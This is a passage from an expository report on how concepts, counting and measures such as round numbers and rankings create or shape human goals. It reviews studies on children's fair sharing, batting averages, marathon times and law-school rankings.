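The rats needed no concept for this, only the ability to discriminate the cue. If association can create final ends in a rat, then new final ends don't require concepts. But concepts might extend the process to things that nobody can see or hear. Rigoli considers a person whose community approves of her attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents. She might come to value each of these separately, and then infer that she really values "respecting tradition". The concept would give her a new, more general end, which she could pursue in situations where nobody had ever rewarded her for doing so. Rigoli stresses that nobody has tested this explanation, and that existing studies of the process have used concrete signals such as lights and tones.

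### Goals taken from other people

People often don't need repeated rewards to start pursuing something, because being told that it is the goal can be enough. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, using abstract images that participants had never seen. They found that such an image could take the place of a reward in learning and produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. They also found evidence that areas at the front of the brain, which help people keep instructions in mind, may shape these signals.

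Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, found a similar result in behaviour with a different design. In each round, students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, of things such as vegetables or monuments. In half the rounds, a correct key brought up "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In the other half, the screen first showed two fractals (intricate abstract patterns), labelled as the goal and the non-goal, and a correct key then brought up the goal fractal without its label. Someone pressing keys at random would be right a third of the time.

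In one experiment, the fractals changed on every trial, and students were right 65% of the time with fractals and 79% with points. In a second, the same two fractals were used throughout, and accuracy was 76% with fractals and again 79% with points. The researchers analysed 93 students in the second experiment and reported 90 in the first, though the first experiment's statistics imply 82. The remaining gap seems partly motivational, since students in both experiments said at the end that getting points had felt slightly more rewarding than getting goal fractals.

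When the fractals stayed the same, the students also came to like the goal fractal more than the other one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference in liking was 0.05 before the instructions, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.65 by the end. This is the most suggestive result for the shaping view, because it may mean that pursuing an arbitrary thing as a goal can make people fond of it. But the students saw the goal fractal after every correct answer, about three times as often as the other one, and people may like what they have seen more often. It would help to know whether the students would still have pressed a key to see the goal fractal once it was no longer the goal.

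Rigoli gives a more general reason for caution about instructed goals. A person told to read some words aloud and ignore their colours may attach no value to reading them, and may comply because she wants to feel capable, avoid boredom, be obedient or win the experimenter's admiration. The students working with fractals likewise probably took on their goal because of wants they already had, and they were earning course credit.

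Adopting a goal also doesn't seem to erase what a person already finds rewarding. Someone can look for the worst dish on a menu without wanting to eat it. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick sometimes the best of several options and sometimes the worst. Whether an option fitted the current instruction mattered more than how rewarding it was, both for what people chose and for most of the brain activity previously linked to value. But the researchers also detected separate signals of expected reward.

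*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh pros and cons carefully while selecting a goal, but once they are pursuing it, they mainly value progress towards it. If this is right, the herder's older wants might determine whether he takes on the goal of 100 sheep, but then have little effect on how frustrated he feels at 97. The hypothesis would explain why he refuses a good offer that day, but it leaves open whether he would choose the same goal again if he reconsidered.

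People may also adopt goals from others without any instruction. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched someone attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves, though nobody had rewarded the attacker. Rigoli suggests that the children inferred that the attacker wanted to damage the doll, and adopted that goal. If people generally do this, a herder could start wanting 100 sheep just by seeing his neighbour strive for them, but he would need the concept of a hundred to recognise his neighbour's goal. The direct evidence is poor. In a 2004 study by Henk Aarts and colleagues, reading about a person trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. Rigoli acknowledges that this result, if anything, counts against his suggestion.

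### Values in the way an agent divides its options

This report has so far treated the state space as a neutral list of situations to which the agent then adds values. Aronowitz argues that this account is incomplete for humans, because some of a person's values are contained in how she divides up the possibilities.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that the religious law matters. But she still separates Shabbat from the other days when she plans her week, counts days from sunset, and decides on lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because in one sense she has stopped caring whether she mixes meat and dairy, but in another she still cares.

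The argument depends on where state spaces come from. Aronowitz imagines three robots in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges, one finds the way out and one clears the paths. A designer would give the trimmer a model that includes the height of the hedges, while the navigator might need only a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's job from its state space alone, but only because the designer chose the state space to suit the job. Each robot's values are all in its rewards, and its state space only reflects them.

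Human state spaces have other sources. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely to press when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Other divisions come from a person's past, as Masha's do. Aronowitz holds that human state spaces are part of what a person values, because they contain information about values that can't be inferred from what the person now finds rewarding.

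The evidence supports Aronowitz's premise better than her conclusion. French and German speakers may divide up a walk differently without wanting different things. Aronowitz says she knows of no study of whether people's past values survive in their present state spaces, and infers that they do from how slowly memories update. Even if Masha's question affects what she eats, she may not want to keep meat and dairy apart. If somebody hands her a cheeseburger and she eats it happily, then on an action-based theory of desire she has no such want, only an old habit of sorting food.

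A new concept has no effect on what someone pursues until it enters into the options they actually compare. People who lack the concept of jai alai, a ball game, can't ask themselves whether to play it, but people who have the concept may never ask either. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks whichever option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. He buys the wrong windows even though he has the concept he needs and wants the right thing.

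Aronowitz's most interesting case for the shaping view is Zaid, who doesn't care about birds. He spends a lot of time with his brother, who knows all about them, and gradually comes to classify things as his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values. On the rival view, he has only cluttered his thinking with distinctions that are useless to him. If she is right, a way of classifying things can give a person a reason to want something new, even if wanting it serves nothing he already wants.

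She admits that she isn't sure this verdict is intuitive. Zaid could also make his values coherent by dropping the distinctions, and she allows that people in his position may revise either side. Her argument concerns what Zaid has reason to want, and leaves open whether people like him do come to care. If he did start choosing bird-safe windows, his fondness for his brother would be an obvious explanation. One could test it by checking whether he kept choosing them after the two had fallen out.

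## Counting and fair sharing

The effects of learning to count are easier to study than the effects of Zaid's time with his brother. Children learn to count at different ages and some adults never do, so researchers can give cookies to people who can count and people who can't, and compare how they share them.

Most of this research concerns sharing. A child who wants to share fairly has to decide what would be fair and then hand out that amount. If counting only helps the child hand out the amount, it is a new means to an aim the child already had. If it also affects what the child considers fair, it may change the aim.

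### What number words add

Without counting, adults and infants can tell 8 dots from 16 at a glance, but nobody can tell 15 from 16 this way. This approximate sense of quantity depends on ratio, so the larger two groups are, the more they must differ for anyone to notice. People can also keep exact track of up to three or four objects by following each one separately. A herder with only these two abilities couldn't tell that 39 sheep had come home instead of 40.

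The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no word for any exact number, not even for one, according to Michael Frank and colleagues in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). The researchers laid out spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. When the spools stayed in view in a line, the adults could place a balloon next to each one and nearly always got the number right. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first, or dropped objects one at a time into a can. They also made mistakes when the spools were in view but ran at right angles to the line they had to make, so memory was not the only difficulty.

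So the Pirahã could aim at having exactly as many balloons as spools, much as the herder who can't count could want a sheep for every notch on a stick. But they couldn't reliably keep track of an exact amount from one time or place to another. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for doing this, so the words seem very much like a new means.

The Pirahã differ from other peoples in many ways besides their lack of number words. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi avoided this problem in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022) by testing 30 adults from a single people, the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and vary in how high they can count. The researchers asked each adult to match groups of objects, and estimated the group size at which that person began to approximate. People matched exactly only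 within the range they could count. Differences between cultures can't easily explain this result, though people who often need exact quantities may both learn to count higher and get more practice at matching.

Researchers disagree about whether people have concepts of exact numbers before they learn to count. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued that children start with the principles of counting and need to learn only the words, while Susan Carey argues that children build the concepts by learning to count. Pitt and colleagues' result favours Carey, at least for numbers above four. The Pirahã evidence is more ambiguous, because someone who pairs balloons with spools may understand exact equality or just be following a procedure that guarantees it. Véronique Izard and colleagues found in 2014 that young children can use such pairing without realising that swapping one object for another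 leaves the number the same. *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count* (Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) takes the middle position that learning to count and learning that groups have exact sizes are probably separate achievements, but come at around the same time.

The dispute affects how to read the sharing studies because they test only whether children can count. Any effect could come from the counting procedure, the concept of exact number, or both.

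### Cookies for a hard worker

In industrialised countries, children's ability to count is so closely tied to their age that it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Tsimane' children learn to count in the same way, but later and at more varied ages. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested 70 of them, aged 3 to 12. To find out who could count, they asked each child to move a given number of chips from one sheet of paper to another, starting with four.

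Each child then heard about two children who went to pick bananas. One worked hard and brought back many, and the other didn't and brought back few. Pictures showed 18 bananas beside the hard worker and 4 beside the other. The child then divided either four or ten paper cookies between the two. Each child did this only once, because the Tsimane' children were not used to experiments.

The researchers left out nine children who couldn't say who had worked harder, and five who gave the hard worker fewer cookies. Of the remaining 56, 14 of the 33 who couldn't count (42%) gave the hard worker more, compared with 17 of the 23 who could (74%). All the others split the cookies equally. (One sentence of the manuscript swaps the labels and has 19 of the 33 favouring the hard worker, but its table of individual children gives 14.)

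In a regression that also included age and the number of cookies, counting was the only significant predictor (p = 0.033). Its coefficient implies that the odds of favouring the hard worker were about 4.6 times as high for children who could count. This estimate is very rough because there were so few children, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 19.

With ten cookies, 8 of the 11 counters and 5 of the 16 non-counters favoured the hard worker (p = 0.048). With four cookies, 9 of the 12 counters and 9 of the 17 non-counters did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). If counting is a tool, its effect should be weaker with four cookies, since a child can divide four cookies three to one without counting. But the regression showed no reliable sign that the effect of counting depended on the number of cookies, so this pattern may also be due to chance.

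The study is correlational, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that something else associated with counting could explain the result. Age is an obvious possible explanation, since the children in the ten-cookie group who could count were about nine on average, while those who couldn't were between six and seven. But the regression corrects for age, and the three children who could count and split ten cookies equally were 9, 10 and 12, so being older doesn't seem to have made children more likely to reward work.

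Jara-Ettinger and colleagues doubt that counting changed these children's idea of fairness from equality to merit, because other studies have found that children already take work into account when they are probably too young to understand exact number. In a 2012 study by Nicolas Baumard and colleagues, for example, three-year-olds gave more to whoever had contributed more when they couldn't divide things equally, such as when they had one big cookie and one small one. So a Tsimane' child who can't count may well think that the hard worker deserves more, but split the cookies equally because she can't work out how much more.

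Most of the non-counters with ten cookies divided them exactly five and five. They could have done this without any idea of five, by dealing out the cookies one at a time. Giving the hard worker a suitably larger share is more difficult, though they could still have made one pile that looked bigger. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children avoided this because they prefer exact rules they can justify when fairness is at stake. If that is right, counting may have made an unequal split acceptable to children, but it didn't teach them to value hard work.

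### Preschoolers who meant to share equally

In *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues (2016) studied the simpler question of whether preschoolers who can count are better at splitting things equally. They tested American children between two and a half and five and a half. They classed children as able to count if they twice put six toy ducks into a pretend pond when asked. In the first experiment, 73 children divided toy dinosaurs between two stuffed animals, once with four dinosaurs and once with six, in either order. In the second, 92 children divided stickers between themselves and a puppet who was feeling "very sad".

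In both experiments, children who could count were more likely to split things equally than children who couldn't. With age controlled for, their odds were about 3 times as high in the first experiment and 4.9 times as high in the second. The first result is borderline (p = 0.05) and the second is much firmer (p = 0.002). Age made no reliable difference in either experiment once the researchers controlled for counting.

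Tsimane' children who could count were less likely to share equally, while American children who could count were more likely to. This makes sense if counting helps children carry out whichever division they think the situation calls for. If counting simply made children want equality more, or less, we would expect the same pattern in both groups.

The American children's mistakes also suggest that they meant to be fair. When they divided stickers unequally with the puppet, they gave it more than half 42 times and less than half 39 times. Children who just wanted more stickers would have made most of their mistakes in their own favour. The children who could count were not more generous overall, but their unequal splits tended to be closer to equal.

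Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2019), in *Explaining early moral hypocrisy*, asked whether preschoolers who share unequally lack the motivation or the skill. They found that counting accounted for older children's tendency to share more equally, but it did not predict whether children endorsed equal sharing or how they judged other people's sharing. In *Why your preschooler isn’t sharing*, an article about this research for parents in Motherly, the researchers write that counters were about twice as likely to share fairly. They add that children of all ages said they "gave the same" to each recipient, whatever they had done, and conclude that even the youngest knew they should share equally. The children's answer could also mean some of them couldn't see the two piles were different. On either reading, the children had the idea of equal shares before they could count.

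These results are correlational too. In *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers* (2022), the same three researchers studied 316 children, giving some of them five minutes of counting practice and comparing them with a control group. The children who practised shared more fairly afterwards than before. In the first of two studies, they practised by counting animals on cards, according to UC Irvine's *UCI-led study shows sharing behavior among young children may be related to counting skills* (2022). This helped children who had not yet mastered counting, especially the older ones, though the sample was small and the analysis exploratory. In the second study, the researchers made the practice more like the sharing task and also asked children to count the stickers as they shared them.

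Five minutes of practice is probably too short for a child to acquire the concept of exact number. The practice more likely reminded children to use what they already partly knew, and in the second study it came close to showing them how to do the task. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when somebody gains a new concept. They are better evidence that counting is a means to fair shares, because children shared fairly more often once they had a method in mind. But when an adult asks a child to count the stickers, the child may guess that the adult cares how many each person gets, and share fairly for that reason.

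Children can also share equally without counting. Pepper and Hunting (1998), in *Preschoolers' Counting and Sharing*, gave preschoolers sharing tasks in which counting was difficult, and the children found other ways, such as using one recipient to mark where each round of dealing began. This makes it a little puzzling that so many of the American non-counters failed to divide four toys equally. They may not have thought of dealing, or the instructions may have discouraged them, since the experimenter had invited them to give each animal "whichever toys you want".

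Sharing may also influence how children think about number. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* cites evidence that children understand division better when they meet it as a problem about sharing things out. A child who already wants fair shares has a reason to be interested in number.

### Self-control, perspective taking and maturity

Perhaps some children know what is fair and are able to share fairly, but can't resist keeping more for themselves. Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, played 64 Korean three- and four-year-olds a story about a child whose mother had told him not to eat some candies before dinner. In one version he sat in front of the candies and resisted them, and in the other he went off to play with Lego. Children who heard the first version then gave an anonymous child an average of 3.03 of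 their seven stickers, compared with 1.75 for those who heard the second. The two groups gave similar answers about how many stickers it would be fair to give.

Lee and Song left out nine children who had failed to count the stickers, so self-control seems to matter even among children who can count. But a lack of self-control can't explain why the American preschoolers gave away too many stickers about as often as too few. In their 2022 study, Chernyak, Harris and Cordes also found that counting predicted fair sharing after they allowed for age, working memory and cognitive control. The most likely explanation is that self-control affects how much children are willing to give up, and counting affects how accurately they divide things.

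Sobel and Blankenship (2021), in *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children’s developing preferences for equitable distributions*, studied children's choices when equal shares would leave the recipients with unequal totals. Pony has three stickers, Foxy has one, and Kitty has four to give away. Kitty can give them two each, or give Foxy three and Pony one so that both end up with four. Seven- and eight-year-olds tended to choose the second option, while younger children showed no clear preference.

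The younger children don't seem to have been held back by their understanding of number. Most five- and six-year-olds (87%) could tell from pictures whether both recipients would end up with the same amount. Among 48 three- to five-year-olds, those who could tell were no more likely than those who couldn't to choose the option that left Pony and Foxy with equal amounts. Whose perspective the children took made a small difference. Of the three- to six-year-olds who answered for Foxy, 64% chose the equal option, compared with 46% of those who answered for Pony (p = 0.05).

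These children only had to pick one of two pictures. They didn't have to work out how many stickers to give or hand any over, so if counting matters because it helps children produce fair shares, it should matter less here. If learning about number made children care more about equality, we might expect the children who understood the pictures to choose equality more often, and they didn't. However, 48 children is a small sample, and Sobel and Blankenship tested whether they could see who had more, not whether they could count.

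Children who can count may simply be more mature and do everything more carefully. In *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2021) compared two tasks in which the right answer was to give a puppet five stickers out of ten. In the sharing task, the puppet was sad because it had no stickers. In the helping task, it needed five more stickers to finish a puzzle and had accidentally knocked ten out of reach. Among the 85 children, counting ability predicted how close they came to five when sharing, but not when helping. Sohail and colleagues conclude that children use counting specifically to balance one person's claims against another's, and that it is not just a sign of general development.

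Their results are more mixed than this suggests. In the helping task, 45% of the children handed over all ten stickers, which is sensible when somebody has dropped them and requires no counting. Counting predicted sharing only among children who did the helping task first. In that group, each additional point on a counting scale from 0 to 6 was associated with a split about half a sticker closer to equal. Among children who did the sharing task first, the regression implies almost no relationship, because poor counters in this group shared much more accurately than those in the other. Counting also didn't reliably predict which children would give exactly five.

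So the contrast with helping is only weak evidence against maturity as the explanation. The counting practice in the 2022 study is better evidence, because five minutes of practice can't have made the children more mature.

### Whether exact number changes what seems fair

Learning exact number gives a child new possible goals, such as giving a hard worker exactly seven cookies out of ten. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children who learn that a pile of cookies has an exact size may also start to think of merit as an amount, so that a certain difference in effort calls for a certain difference in reward.

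They did not test this, and their data provide little evidence about it. Among the children who favoured the hard worker when dividing ten cookies, five of the eight counters gave him seven, while four of the five non-counters gave him six. Perhaps the counters had a more definite idea of what he deserved, but none of them gave him eight, which would have been closest to his share of the bananas.

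Chernyak, Turnbull and colleagues (2020), in *Counting promotes proportional moral evaluation in preschool-aged children*, came closer to testing whether counting can change a moral judgment. They showed 130 children, averaging nearly five years old, pairs of cartoon animals that each gave the child some stickers, and asked which animal was nicer. In the hardest case, one animal gave one of its two stickers and the other gave two of its eight. Most children chose the animal that gave two. Children who had counted both what each animal started with and what it gave were more likely to favour the animal that had started with fewer stickers (p = 0.015). Counting only what the animals started with did not have this effect.

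The researchers think that counting helped the children consider what proportion each animal gave. But they found no sign that the effect was smaller when both animals gave half of what they had, even though proportion is then no reason to prefer the poorer one. Replacing the stickers with playdough, which gives children nothing to count, shifted their judgments in the same direction. How well a child could count made no difference, though half of the children got every question on the counting test right. The prompts therefore seem to have changed what the children noticed, without the children needing a new concept of number.

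Older children in the study were more likely than younger ones to prefer the animal that gave two of its eight stickers. Perhaps, as children become more confident with whole numbers, they start to judge generosity by the number of stickers given and overlook how many the giver had. If so, learning about number can change what children consider generous, sometimes for the worse. But the study compared children of different ages and did not follow any of them as they learned to count.

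The results mostly fit the weakest form of the claim, that concepts provide new means. Many children seem to want equal shares, or a larger share for the person who worked harder, before they can count, and counting helps them divide things that way. Turning "a fair share" into "five each" is a case of specification. None of these studies shows a child pursuing a number for its own sake, as adults may do with round numbers.

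An experiment could look for something stronger by using a division that is fair but numerically unequal. Suppose two children are to share three cookies, one of which is as big as the other two together. It would be fair to give one child the big cookie and the other both small ones. If children who had recently learned to count refused this division because one isn't equal to two, and kept refusing after both recipients said they were happy with it, that would suggest that equal numbers had started to matter to them apart from fairness. If they accepted it as readily as children who couldn't count, then counting would seem to have given them only another way to be fair.

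## Round numbers and measures that become goals

A preference for equal numbers of cookies would have had something to do with fairness, but adults often work towards numbers they have much less reason to prefer. The herder's 100 is round only because people count in tens. If they counted in eights, they would write that number as 144, and he might aim for 64 sheep instead, which they would write as 100.

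If a man cares more about reaching 100 sheep than 101, his liking for sheep can't explain the difference. Similarly, when people try harder just below a round number than just above it, the fact that they already wanted more of the same thing can't fully explain why. Either somebody rewards them for reaching the number, or they have come to care about the number itself.

### Batting averages and test scores

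A baseball player's batting average is his hits divided by his official attempts, or at-bats, and is given to three decimal places. An average of .300 means three hits in every ten at-bats. The difference between .299 and .300 is one hit in a thousand at-bats, and no player gets a thousand at-bats in a season.

In *Round Numbers as Goals* (2011), Devin Pope and Uri Simonsohn studied about three decades of batting averages from the American major leagues. Players were four times as likely to finish the season at .300 as at .299. Some did this by choosing when to swing. In *Do round numbers always become reference points?*, Nakamura (2019) reports that the batters in Pope and Simonsohn's study who could reach .300 with a hit on their last turn never took a walk. A walk helps the team by putting the player on first base, but it doesn't change his average.

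It's less clear that these batters also hit better. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *hitters connect with average on the line* (2010), players who stood at .298 or .299 before their last at-bat hit .463 in it, an average that would be extraordinary over a season. But Scott and Birnbaum (2010), in *Do Motivated Players Have Higher Batting Averages?*, argue that this figure comes from how last at-bats are selected. A player who gets the hit he needs often stops there, so the hit remains his last at-bat, while a player who makes an out usually bats again, which drops the out from the sample.

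Scott and Birnbaum found 121 last turns at the plate in which a hit would have lifted the player to .300. After 50 of these, a substitute replaced the player or he sat out the remaining games, apparently to protect his average. Without those 50, the players made 20 hits in 67 at-bats, an average of .299. Scott and Birnbaum then examined every turn in a team's last two games in which a hit would have lifted the batter to .300, regardless of the outcome. These batters made 155 hits in 517 at-bats, almost exactly their average for the season.

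This corrects a claim about skill that Pope and Simonsohn hadn't made, and it strengthens the evidence that players want to finish at .300. They can't hit better just by wanting to, but they can stop playing. Someone who only wanted to be a better hitter, or to help his team win, would have no reason to sit out the last games of the season. (Managers decide on substitutions, so in some cases it may be the manager who cares about the player's average.)

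Pope and Simonsohn's second study used over four million scores from 1994 to 2001 on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Scores then went up in steps of ten to a maximum of 1600. The data included only each student's last score, so retaking the test removed a student's earlier score from the data. There were gaps just below 1000, 1100, 1200 and so on, which suggests that students who had just missed a round score were more likely to retake the test.

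The Association for Psychological Science's *Students Are More Likely to Retake the SAT if Their Score Ends* reports that Simonsohn checked admissions data and found that universities had accepted students with 1390 as often as students with 1400. He concluded that the motivation to reach 1400 came from within. But a student who believes that universities prefer 1400 wants it as a means of getting in, even if she is wrong.

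In a third study, people imagined running laps of a track. They were more likely to say they would run another lap if they had just finished 19 than if they had just finished 20. Universities and baseball clubs don't reward people for the number of laps they run, so this result is harder to explain by outside rewards. However, people were only saying what they would do in an imagined run.

### Marathon times

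Hardly any marathon runners win money. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) collected more than 9.5 million finishing times for *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, most of them from races in the United States. They found that 51.4% more people finished in the last minute before three hours than in the first minute after it. The difference was 29.6% at four hours and 21.7% at three and a half, but under 10% at the less round times of 3:20 and 3:40.

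Some of these runners had been aiming at a round time from early on. A runner on pace to finish in three hours passes the ten-kilometre mark in about 42 minutes and 40 seconds, and there was already a small cluster of runners around that time, even though it isn't a round number. Others sped up near the end. About a quarter of runners sped up over the last 2.2 kilometres, but about 35% of those just on course for a round time did. Those runners were also less likely to slow down badly.

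Runners could change their target during the race. Allen and colleagues identified runners who were on pace at halfway to beat a round time by at least 15 minutes but then slowed down. Such a runner might have set out to run 3:40 and been unable to do it by 30 kilometres. These runners' finishing times also clustered slightly just under slower round times, such as four hours. Some of them had probably adopted the slower time as a goal only during the race.

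The round-number times that qualify runners for the Boston Marathon don't seem to explain most of the clusters. Three hours had not been a qualifying time since 1989, and leaving out runners whose qualifying time fell on the mark made little difference at most marks. Official pacesetters, who run at the speed needed for a particular time, can't account for the clusters either, because the pattern also appeared across 3,268 races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no pacesetters. Runners also seem to be doing more than noticing the first digits of their time, since those change at 3:20 and 3:40 as well as at 3:30.

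Runners may aim for times just under a round number because they tell other people their times, and those people may be much more impressed by 3:59 than by 4:01. Nothing above rules this out. Allen and colleagues accept that it could be part of the effect, but point out that somebody is then still judging times by round numbers, even if it's the runner's friends and not the runner. That is a fair answer if the question is whether round numbers affect behaviour. It's less helpful for deciding what the runner wants, because a runner who is after her friends' admiration wants the time only as a means of getting it.

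### Why a target makes people stop at it

Economists call a level that divides outcomes into gains and losses a reference point. A simple model shows how one can produce these clusters.

Let t be the number of minutes by which a runner beats five hours, and let r be her target, so that r is 60 if she is aiming for four hours. Suppose each minute above r is worth 1 to her, and each minute below r is worth λ, where λ is greater than 1. The value to her of her time is then

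b(t) = t − r, if t is at least r

b(t) = −λ(r − t), if t is less than r

Saving a minute also takes effort, and each minute takes more than the one before. The runner does best to keep saving minutes until the next one would take more effort than it is worth. If the effort needed for the next minute is still below 1 when she reaches r, she carries on and beats her target. If it rises above λ before she gets there, she falls short. If it is between 1 and λ at r, the last minute before the target was worth the effort and the next one isn't, so she stops exactly at r.

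Suppose cutting the next minute takes t/a units of effort, where a is higher for fitter runners. If λ were 1, the target would have no effect, and each runner would stop cutting time when t reached a. A runner with an a of 54 would finish in 4:06. If λ is 1.2, everyone with an a between 50 and 60, who would have finished between 4:00 and 4:10, finishes in exactly 4:00. Even a runner with no hope of finishing in four hours tries harder, because each minute over four hours hurts more. With an a of 40, she finishes in 4:12 instead of 4:20.

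Real runners can't control their times this precisely, and many leave themselves a margin, so their finishing times are spread over the last few minutes before the mark.

Allen and colleagues show that two other kinds of preference would also produce clusters. Minutes beyond the target might be worth less and less, so that people ease off after reaching it. Or there might be a bonus, J, just for reaching the target. With the same costs as before and no other difference between gains and losses, a runner who would have stopped at a pushes on to r if

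J > (r − a)² / 2a

For the runner with an a of 54, the right-hand side is one third, so a bonus worth only a third of a minute is enough to make her run six minutes faster. Those six minutes are worth 6 to her even without the bonus, and the extra effort takes away 6⅓, so the bonus only has to make up the difference. A large cluster of finishers therefore doesn't show that runners care a great deal about round numbers. Many of them may care only a little, but be in a position where a small bonus is enough to make them run faster.

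The target r and the value of λ are inputs to the model. It would work just as well if r were 3:57, or if a coach fined the runner for every minute over four hours. Finding out why people choose round numbers, and whether they want them for their own sake, requires other evidence.

### When .300 does not matter

Nakamura looked for players who might have less reason to care about .300. A player with three hits in only ten at-bats averages .300, but nobody thinks he is one of the best hitters in the league. Both the Japanese and the American leagues therefore recognise a season average as an official record only if the player has a minimum number of at-bats.

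The data covered 2005 to 2018 and included players with at least 200 at-bats. In Japan, 28 players finished at .300 and only 3 at .299. In the United States, 57 finished at .300 and 22 at .299. Nakamura tested the difference by comparing the number of players at .300 or .301 with the number at .298 or .299. The difference was highly significant in both countries among players who had reached the official minimum, but not significant in either country among those who hadn't (z = 1.50 in Japan and 1.48 in the United States, where about 1.96 is the usual threshold).

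Nakamura concludes that a round number can't become a reference point by itself. In Japan, .300 is a common cutoff for a top hitter, which may be why the effect was stronger there. A player without enough at-bats can't prove he is a top hitter by reaching .300, so he may not try for it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The numbers for players who reached the minimum were 23 against 2 in Japan and 48 against 13 in the United States. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 5 against 1 and 9 against 9 for players who didn't reach it. With so few players, a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is absent. The subtraction is also only approximate, because the paper's group sizes don't match its totals. It divides 1,436 Japanese players into groups of 743 and 818, which make 1,561, and 4,630 American players into groups of 2,561 and 2,081, which make 4,642.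 Some players must have been counted twice or wrongly.

If Nakamura is right, players want to hit .300 largely because of what other people will conclude about them. Allen and colleagues point out that baseball statistics also affect what players earn later, so the batting results may reflect ordinary financial motives. Neither explanation fits the imaginary laps very well. Perhaps round numbers attract people slightly on their own, and much more when people treat them as marks of success.

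### Putting unlike things on one scale

Batting averages and marathon times measure things that players and runners already cared about. Other measures combine several qualities that people had never thought of as amounts of the same thing. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as quantities on a common scale.

Suppose a law school called North takes students with excellent grades, while another called South is better at finding its graduates jobs and also runs a free clinic for poor people. An applicant can ask which school has the better students, or which would suit her, but the question of which is best may have no answer. A magazine then gives North 80 points for grades and 60 for jobs, and gives South 60 and 90. If it counts both equally, North averages 70 and South 75, so South ranks as the better law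 school. If grades count for 70% and jobs for 30%, North ranks higher, by 74 to 69.

Either way, each school now has a position that it can compare with any other school's and try to improve. The formula also sets how much of one quality makes up for a shortage of another. Because it gives no points for the clinic, South could rise by closing the clinic and spending the money on scholarships for students with high grades. "Being the fifth-best law school" is a new possible goal in a stronger sense than "owning 100 sheep", because the position did not exist until somebody chose the weights.

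This is roughly what happened to American law schools, according to a study by Espeland and Michael Sauder that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes in *Value Capture* (2024). He reports that before the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank law schools, applicants often visited schools, talked to people and read about what each school was trying to do. Some schools specialised in research, some in corporate law and some in serving local communities. Choosing between them led many applicants to think about what they wanted from a legal career.

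Once the rankings came out, most applicants relied on them. A school that stuck to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and soon lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their original missions. Nguyen grants that this doesn't show any change in what administrators valued, since they had to chase the ranking to keep their schools going. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care, because employers look at rankings. But Espeland and Sauder, who studied applicants' online discussions, thought a majority cared about the rankings directly.

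Posts in a discussion forum are weak evidence of this. An applicant who writes that she just wants to go to the best school she can get into may have stopped asking why, or may think the reason is too obvious to mention. She may also have had no clear idea of what she wanted from law school before she saw the ranking. In that case the ranking defined "a good law school" for her, much as 100 defined "a big herd".

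Nguyen's example of countries is better in one way, because there were no formal rewards. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that the committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, though a higher place brought no money or other concrete benefit. They may still have expected a higher place to impress voters or other governments. A government can also pursue a ranking without anybody in it wanting the ranking for its own sake.

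### Counting one's own steps and pages

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) studied what happens when people see a count of something they do for fun. In the first of six experiments, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring simple shapes. Etkin told them that their pay didn't depend on speed or quality. Half saw a running count on the screen of the shapes they had finished. The students who saw the count coloured 8.7 shapes on average, compared with 6.9 for the others. They also used fewer colours, and independent judges found their work less creative. They seemed to enjoy the colouring less, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.062).

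The same thing happened with walking and reading. In the second experiment, students could choose to wear a pedometer and look at it during the day, and all but four of those given the choice did so. They walked further than students whose pedometers Etkin had taped shut, but said they enjoyed walking less. However, the step counts, which Etkin reports as logarithms, correspond to about 2,900 steps for the first group and 1,100 for the second, surprisingly few for a student's whole day. Perhaps the students who could see the count were also more careful to keep the pedometer on and in the right position.

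Etkin argues that a count makes an activity feel like work by drawing attention to how much one has done. In the fourth experiment, some students first read that reading is useful and educational. A page counter still made them read more, but it no longer reduced their enjoyment. In another test, Etkin gave half of the 300 participants the goal of reading as many pages as possible. The counter reduced enjoyment for people without this goal and seemed to increase it slightly for those with it (p = 0.079).

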